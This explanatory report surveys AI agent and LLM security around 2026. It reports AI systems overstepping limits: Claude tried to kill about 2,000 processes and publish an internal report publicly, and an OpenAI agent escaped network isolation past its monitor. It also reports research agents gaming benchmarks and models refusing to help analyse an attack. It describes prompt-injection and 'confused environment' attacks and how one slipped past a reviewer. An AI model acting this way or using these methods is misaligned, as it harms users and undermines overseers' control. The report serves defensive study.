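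Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not show them to Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode, or against two other Claude models. Willison reported that Anthropic's Cat Wu had told an audience, before these results came out, that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

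*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, published on 26 August by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026), describes an attack on this set-up. The user asks Claude to summarise a web page, and the page leads it to download an archive. The archive contains a program that Claude rightly refuses to run. Claude instead writes a replacement, which unintentionally loads a malicious file from the same archive. In the tests, the attacker's code opened the calculator, a harmless way to show that it could have done almost anything the user could do.

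Crosley reports that the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs, and that two configurations of another version worked in three and four of five runs, respectively.

| | Trajectory Labs | Rehberger |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Three Claude models in Auto Mode | Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode |
| Attacks | 72 scenarios, tuned on the older Claude Opus 4.7 | Two versions of one attack, built for this set-up |
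| Success means | An irreversible harmful action, such as leaking data or fraud | The attacker's code runs on the user's machine |
| Attempts | 720 per model | 15 |
| Successes | 0 | 10 |

Trajectory Labs' finding of zero successes in 720 attempts is sound for the attacks it used. If all the attempts were independent, the result would give 95% confidence that attacks of this kind succeed less than about 0.4% of the time. But each scenario was run ten times, and those runs are nearly copies of the same test. If only the 72 scenarios are counted, then at the same confidence level, an attack could still work reliably in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

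The test also could not show much about Auto Mode itself, because attacks rarely succeeded even without it. With the permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The low success rate is therefore mostly due to the models' training or to the difficulty of transferring attacks tuned on an older model. In the same test, OpenAI's own automatic reviewer reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

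Rehberger's figure is much less precise, because ten successes in 15 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 88%. The figure also leaves out any attacks that Rehberger tried and abandoned, and it applies only when the user sends Claude to the attacker's page. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes his view that the results represent "a motivated attack" but are not comprehensive.

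The two numbers are compatible because the overall success rate measures average-case robustness, while a determined attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose Trajectory Labs had included Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario and it had worked in six of ten runs. The overall success rate would have been 6 out of 730, or 0.8%, which still looks excellent. But an attacker who knew about that scenario would use it every time and succeed more often than not.

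Willison (2026) accepted a reader's argument that Rehberger's method is not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never follows a malicious instruction. Willison calls it a "confused environment attack", in which the files and error messages around the agent make a sensible action harmful. On this definition, the success rate of attacks in a prompt-injection test could fall to zero without the test ever covering this kind of attack. The distinction matters for defence because a filter that looks for planted instructions would not detect it.

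Another researcher, veganmosfet, had got similar results two weeks earlier with a different method (*Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, 2026). A picture in a software project led Claude to work through a long puzzle, and in six of ten trials Claude ended up running untrusted code. The reviewing model gives each action a severity score and blocks anything above 50. In one trial it scored the dangerous step at 78 and blocked it. In another, Claude had combined several steps into one script, and the reviewer scored the command that ran the script at only 15. Even so, veganmosfet called this combination of model and reviewer the hardest prompt-injection target they had seen.

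Other tests also showed progress against existing attacks. On a Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

### Anthropic's response

Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him Auto Mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company regards it as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Crosley adds that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and said the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its internet access. Anthropic did not reply to The Register's request for comment, and The Next Web later found no public response.

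Rehberger considers this a mixed message after the publicity for a 0.00% success rate. Crosley thinks both statements can be true but that Anthropic should not have presented the number as a property of the product. The original announcement warned that Auto Mode does not eliminate risk and advised users to review important changes themselves. It also reported a test in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

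In early September, Anthropic released changes that reduced what Auto Mode approves by itself. For example, it now asks before Claude first reads a file outside the project's folders. Crosley found nothing in the release notes showing that the changes would stop Rehberger's attack.

In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected a problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but Auto Mode blocked the command. A reviewer without the agent's reason for stopping a program can classify the command as destructive. Rehberger and Willison recommend running such agents in an isolated environment with limited internet access and no passwords or keys.

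### Accidents without an attacker

Agents also cause trouble when nobody is attacking them. Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of chips, but Auto Mode stopped it. In another case, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public site instead.

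Anthropic also examined user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in Auto Mode. The sample includes only flagged sessions, so these percentages do not measure how often such actions occur in ordinary use. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they were doing.

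A monitor can also misclassify the activity it detects. Crosley describes a case from September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent, supposedly cut off from the internet, reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up web addresses. OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm about twelve minutes later. When OpenAI checked older activity, it found other outside connections that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were, sometimes because it treated a connection as failed when the agent obtained nothing useful. OpenAI then blocked such connections at two independent points, either of which would have prevented the access.

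### How common attacks are

The most specific field figures come from Check Point, a security vendor that benefits when customers worry about attacks. Its *AI Security Report 2026*, as SmarterArticles summarises it, shows that detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts Check Point observed.

A detection means that a program flagged some text as an attack, whether or not the model would have followed it. False alarms can make up a large share of detections. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 200, false alarms alone produce a detection rate of 0.5%, half of Check Point's total. Some genuine detections will come from researchers and companies testing their own systems.

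False alarms explain the level better than the rise, unless Check Point changed its detector or began monitoring different customers. An increase in attacks could plausibly explain the rise, especially since *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for hijacking agents. But two months of one company's data are too little to establish how often attackers try, and they don't show how often anyone loses money or data.

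### Why there have been few disasters

Hijacked agents have not caused the constant, serious losses that laboratory success rates might suggest. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese and colleagues, offered an early explanation. It argued that researchers were studying sophisticated mathematical attacks while real criminals got past machine learning systems with simple tricks. For instance, people who made fake login pages evaded an image-based detector by blurring or altering a company's logo. Such tricks took little effort and worked well enough, so criminals had no reason to calculate an optimal change to every pixel.

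Much of this still applies. The Binance thieves used a fake job interview, which works on people whether or not their employer uses AI. But simple tricks now also work directly on AI systems that can do valuable things. Hijacking a coding agent can give an attacker a developer's passwords, whereas fooling an image classifier in 2022 usually produced only one wrong label. Rehberger and veganmosfet both hijacked coding agents without using gradients.

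An attack that works in a laboratory must meet further conditions to succeed against deployed systems. To steal data, the attacker usually needs an agent that can read the planted text, reach something valuable and send it out, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. Suppose that a planted page reaches 10,000 agents and hijacks 2% of them. If a tenth of the hijacked agents can reach something worth stealing and half of those can send it out, the attacker gets ten victims. That may be worthwhile for a criminal, but it is far fewer victims than a reader might expect from a laboratory success rate of 60%.

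Limiting agents' permissions prevents a lot of harm, but users are loosening those limits. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Auto Mode may help because it ignores the broadest of these rules, but it also encourages people to leave agents unattended for hours.

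Researchers have also found some of the worst flaws before criminals did. A company that runs its own AI service can fix a flaw for all users at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. This works less well for agents on users' own machines, where safety depends partly on each user's set-up.

Finally, victims may not notice an attack or may not report it. In EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, sent data out from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the victim's computer and company network might therefore have held no trace of the theft. For attacks like these, a lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety. But under-reporting explains the lack of large disasters less well, because a company can rarely hide a loss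 of billions of dollars.

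## How researchers explain the gap

Researchers disagree about why so many defences fail. Some argue that language models made an already difficult problem harder to solve, while others say that good defences already exist but many companies don't use them.

### The case that the problem got harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues make the fullest pessimistic argument in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026), an ICML conference paper on large language models (LLMs). Two of its four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had helped break many published defences. The team first made the argument in a 2025 workshop paper with a milder title, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

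Rando and colleagues argue that security problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier attacks that used altered images. In those attacks, the attacker's goal and limits were precise and testers could count the errors, yet researchers failed to solve the problem in a decade. Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work on language models may achieve just as little.

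Jailbreaks are hard to define because there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. If a user pastes in a dangerous passage and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the output is dangerous but the user has gained nothing, so it is unclear whether the attack succeeded. It is also unclear what limits to place on the attacker. For attacks on images, researchers limited how much the attacker could change a picture, so that a picture of a cat still showed a cat. Jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because dangerous instructions are dangerous whatever the user typed to get them.

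Defending a model usually requires finding the strongest attacks, so that developers can train against them. In an image, an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and calculate how much this helps, but words in a text cannot be changed in such small steps. The calculation also needs a numerical goal. Because harmfulness has no direct numerical measure, researchers often use a substitute, such as the likelihood that the model begins its reply with words of agreement. According to Rando and colleagues, people using role-play or persuasion still find stronger attacks than programs do. Developers therefore train mostly against known attacks.

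Evaluation is harder because testers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a developer's output filter uses the same model as the tester's judge, it blocks every answer the judge would flag, so the measured attack success rate is zero even if the model misses many harmful answers. Companies also update chatbots without announcing it, so a tester may be unable to repeat last month's experiment. For data poisoning, a proper comparison requires training a second model on clean data, which can cost millions of dollars.

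This argument fits jailbreaks better than prompt injection. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, because a tester can check, for example, whether the agent sent the email the attacker wanted. They see little hope for defences with principled foundations, but CaMeL has some proven guarantees because ordinary software, rather than a language model, controls the agent's actions. They cite a 2024 study to support their claim that people find the best attacks, and automated attackers have improved greatly since then.

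### Replies to the pessimists

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their argument, including that the field only looks less successful because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that exposing a real danger is worthwhile even when nobody can measure it precisely. But they want researchers who aim at scientific understanding to choose narrower problems, perhaps jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. They reason that if researchers can't solve a narrow problem, there is little hope of solving the broad one. The history of research on altered images suggests a drawback to this advice. Researchers could measure progress on a precise problem for years, but their work didn't produce defences that would stop someone like the boxing pirate.

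Another objection is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that average-case robustness may have improved but worst-case robustness has barely changed, because attackers can still get harmful answers from most models. Whether they are right depends on how long the attacker is assumed to keep trying. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break a later one. An attacker with unlimited time could break both, but one who gives up after an hour would break the first and probably fail against the second.

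Some researchers also argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors. An image classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" but never give a cat that label, whereas a chatbot should not explain how to build a bomb in any context. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They also doubt defences that look for signs of harm in a model's internal activity, because similar detectors for altered images failed.

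The last objection is that several imperfect layers of defense may be enough. Rando and colleagues agree that layers protect users, but worry that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and secret. A company could then mistake a lack of published attacks for security.

### The case that companies choose weak protection

FAR.AI is much more hopeful after testing four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls security today "a choice, not a limit of technology". It argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known type of attack, and that other developers already run defences against each type. Some successful jailbreaks used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

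Differences between topics support this view. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted requests about biology much better than requests about chemical weapons or explosives, so their developers probably knew how to build better safeguards. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave suggested that developers had started with biology and that their small safety teams never addressed the other topics. He also gave a technical reason for the weaker safeguards on chemical weapons. The weapons' names appear in international treaties, and the sensitive information is how to manufacture them, which overlaps with ordinary chemistry.

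The overlap between legitimate and harmful questions doesn't explain all the failures. Half of FAR.AI's test questions stated an intention to hurt people, so no one with a legitimate purpose would need them answered. The models refused essentially all of these questions without a jailbreak, but with one they answered them almost as readily as questions that hid the purpose.

Good safeguards still take time to build. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest ones to more than a year of repeated testing and repair, which began with Anthropic's classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI's layered defences that July. A developer that starts today can copy the published methods but has to adapt them to its own model.

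### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different goals. Rando and colleagues want a defence that withstands the strongest attacker and a rigorous way to check that it does. FAR.AI set a minimum standard based on a static test of attacks that are easy to find, and Timm and colleagues say that meeting it does not guarantee security. Comparing companies under the same attacks can show that some protect their models badly by choice, but not that the best companies face no remaining technical limits.

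The two sides disagree about how winnable the contest is. Gleave, once a pessimist, now thinks defenders can win when a user wants long, detailed help with something harmful. An attack on an image classifier only has to change one output label, but a jailbroken chatbot has to understand the harmful aim and produce thousands of words of help while monitors read its answer and its reasoning. Gleave says even a jailbroken model's reasoning tends to describe openly the harm it is about to help with.

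Splitting a request across conversations is a good answer to this, because no single conversation then needs to reveal the aim. Gleave concedes something similar about topics with both good and bad uses. After an OpenAI test agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the investigators had to use an open-weight model because the closed ones refused to help analyse the attack.

Gleave's claim is also about how much effort an attack takes rather than perfect security. A determined expert can still find a universal jailbreak in the best models, but this typically takes weeks. The developer can then cheaply retrain its filters, which limits how long the jailbreak remains useful. Such a model is still insecure by Rando and colleagues' standard, but for a company trying to keep terrorists from getting weapons advice, requiring weeks of expert work for a short-lived jailbreak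 is a substantial improvement.

### Whether prompt injection will persist

Opinion about prompt injection is more uniformly pessimistic. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025, called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that nobody can fully repair a language model. David C advises limiting the damage and, if the remaining risk is unacceptable, not using a language model for the job. One rule is that an agent reading someone's text should have no more permissions than that person, so an assistant that opens a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do.

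Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI had trained a language model to attack the agent in Atlas, its web browser. This model could test an attack in a simulation, read the agent's private reasoning and revise the attack before submitting it. In one successful attack, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent against the attacks it found, hoping to make new ones require steadily more effort.

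Willison (2025) rejects the idea that such partial protection is normal in security. Programmers who make a mistake in guarding against SQL injection can restore full protection by correcting it, but a defence that stops 99% of prompt injections has no equivalent fix for the other 1%. OpenAI's comparison with scams implies a different standard, since banks accept some fraud and try to keep the losses affordable. That standard suits a shopping assistant better than an agent that controls a hospital's records.

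According to Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, prompt injection was still an unsolved architectural problem in June 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports Fogel's examples of ordinary controls that failed. Some companies let an agent run only commands on an approved list, but the attacker needed no others. In other cases, the agent's output changed the boundaries of the isolated environment meant to contain it.

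These three judgements are weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. All three concern the same kind of model, and David C and Fogel both draw on Willison's ideas and give the same reason, that the model reads instructions and data as one stream. The three sources do have different interests. OpenAI was admitting a flaw in its own product, though the admission also lowers customers' expectations, while Fogel works for a company that sells AI security. None of the three proves that a future model could not separate instructions from data, and Fogel's advice explicitly applies until models and the software around them can do so.

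### What surveys show

Surveys might show whether most specialists share this pessimism, but few specialists answer them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research for *Expert Survey* (2025). Only 53 (about 10%) replied, and each rated just the areas they knew.

Respondents rated each area's importance and tractability on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "Importance" meant that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. "Tractability" meant that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The 76 areas with enough answers were ranked by multiplying their average scores for importance and tractability.

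| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank of 76 | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 | 9 |
| Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 3.75 | 3.75 | 36 | 4 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 | 4 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 51 | 4 |
| Resisting small changes to inputs | 3.25 | 3.00 | 65 | 4 |

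The low rank for jailbreaks and prompt injection fits the pessimistic view, but only four people rated that area. If one of them had given it one more point for tractability, it would have risen from 51st to 44th. A respondent might also give a solvable problem a low tractability score because they think that $10 million is too little, or that companies already spend so much that another $10 million would make no difference.

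All but one of the respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both measures, so they were not pessimistic about the field as a whole. They disagreed most about building AI systems that are robust and verifiable by design, an area that 12 people rated.

Even less is known about the views of people who protect commercial systems. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) invited 76 people who work on red-teaming and interviewed 22, of whom 15 were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) surveyed 12 people. Company staff may know the most about which safeguards work, but confidentiality could make them reluctant to talk.

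### Other explanations

A common explanation is that the attacker moves last, because attackers can study a published defence for as long as they like. This explains why defences do well in static tests and badly afterwards. But moving last helps an attacker only if there is a weakness left to find. The standard remedy for SQL injection still works, even though attackers have had the same advantage against it. Companies that run their own models can also respond to each new attack, which developers of open-weight models cannot do.

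A second explanation is that researchers and companies have poor incentives. Researchers can publish a defence that has survived only their own attacks, and they get little credit for breaking someone else's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a similar problem with commercial chatbots. People who report jailbreaks may have to sign confidentiality agreements, and the company judges how serious the flaw is, even though it has a reason to play it down. Gleave says that one developer treated a jailbreak as an emergency, while another said it had no plans to fix the same kind of flaw. Poor incentives can explain why so many weak defences are published and why some companies leave flaws unfixed, but not why the experts who break defences have not produced a lasting one themselves.

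The systems that researchers are trying to protect also keep changing. Researchers moved from image classifiers to chatbots and then to agents, and each new model may need new safeguards. Gleave estimates that developers should start work on a safeguard about a year before they need it, which is difficult when new models appear every few months. But this does not explain why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, an image dataset that has not changed, has been stuck at about 74% since 2024.

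Financial cost best explains the differences between companies. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. A company would lose little money by annoying a few people who are curious about sake, but it could lose a lot by annoying its programmers, because coding is a major source of revenue. Gleave also thinks developers avoid filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data because they don't want to interfere with the most expensive stage of training. Cost explains much less about academic defences, because the researchers who invent them don't have customers.

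Researchers also disagree about the root cause of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that networks rely on patterns that people can't see but that help to predict the correct label. They altered pictures slightly so that a network mistook, say, a dog for a cat, then labelled these pictures "cat" and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network recognised cats in many unaltered pictures, so the invisible changes must have contained real information about cats.

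If Ilyas and colleagues are right, ordinary training will keep producing fragile networks because fragile patterns improve accuracy. Other researchers attribute the fragility to a shortage of training data or the geometry of high-dimensional space, which would call for different remedies. Several of these causes could operate at once. Settling the dispute might not lead to a fix, since researchers largely agree on what causes prompt injection and still have no general defense against it.

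### Whether AI could do the research

If a shortage of experts is slowing progress, AI agents that do research might speed it up. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten problems, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt was limited to about half an hour on one chip, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours.

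The agents tried to improve three to five safety benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed:

$$\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}$$

A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed three-quarters of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

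The best methods reduced all ten problems, and they still worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems, the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour per agent, a full 48-hour run of five agents would cost roughly $960 in model fees, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time at the rate Chen and colleagues paid.

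Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents could learn from failures and submit the best of about 150 methods, while the people could not revise their ideas. The results on jailbreaks and prompt injection also came largely from static tests. For jailbreaks, the agents trained against three fixed kinds of attack: a string of odd text, a role-play and a rewording. Further, more demanding tests used conversations of up to five turns designed to provoke bad behaviour. But many published defences that passed their inventors' tests later failed against adaptive attacks.

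Monitors also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others built training data that imitated the benchmark.

AI models are much weaker at judging research when no score is available. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that they judge AI safety proposals poorly. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a related weakness in AI-written proposals across four research areas. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals almost as well presented as human papers but much less likely to succeed.

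Automated research is therefore most useful where success can already be measured, and Rando and colleagues complain that language-model security often lacks such measures. Automation may help more with attacks than with defences, because testers can more easily check whether an attack worked than whether a defence will last. OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies that its human testers had missed and that outside reports had not described. Criminals can also automate their attacks, but unlike the developer, they cannot read the agent's private reasoning or test a model before its release. A developer loses both advantages once it publishes the model's weights.
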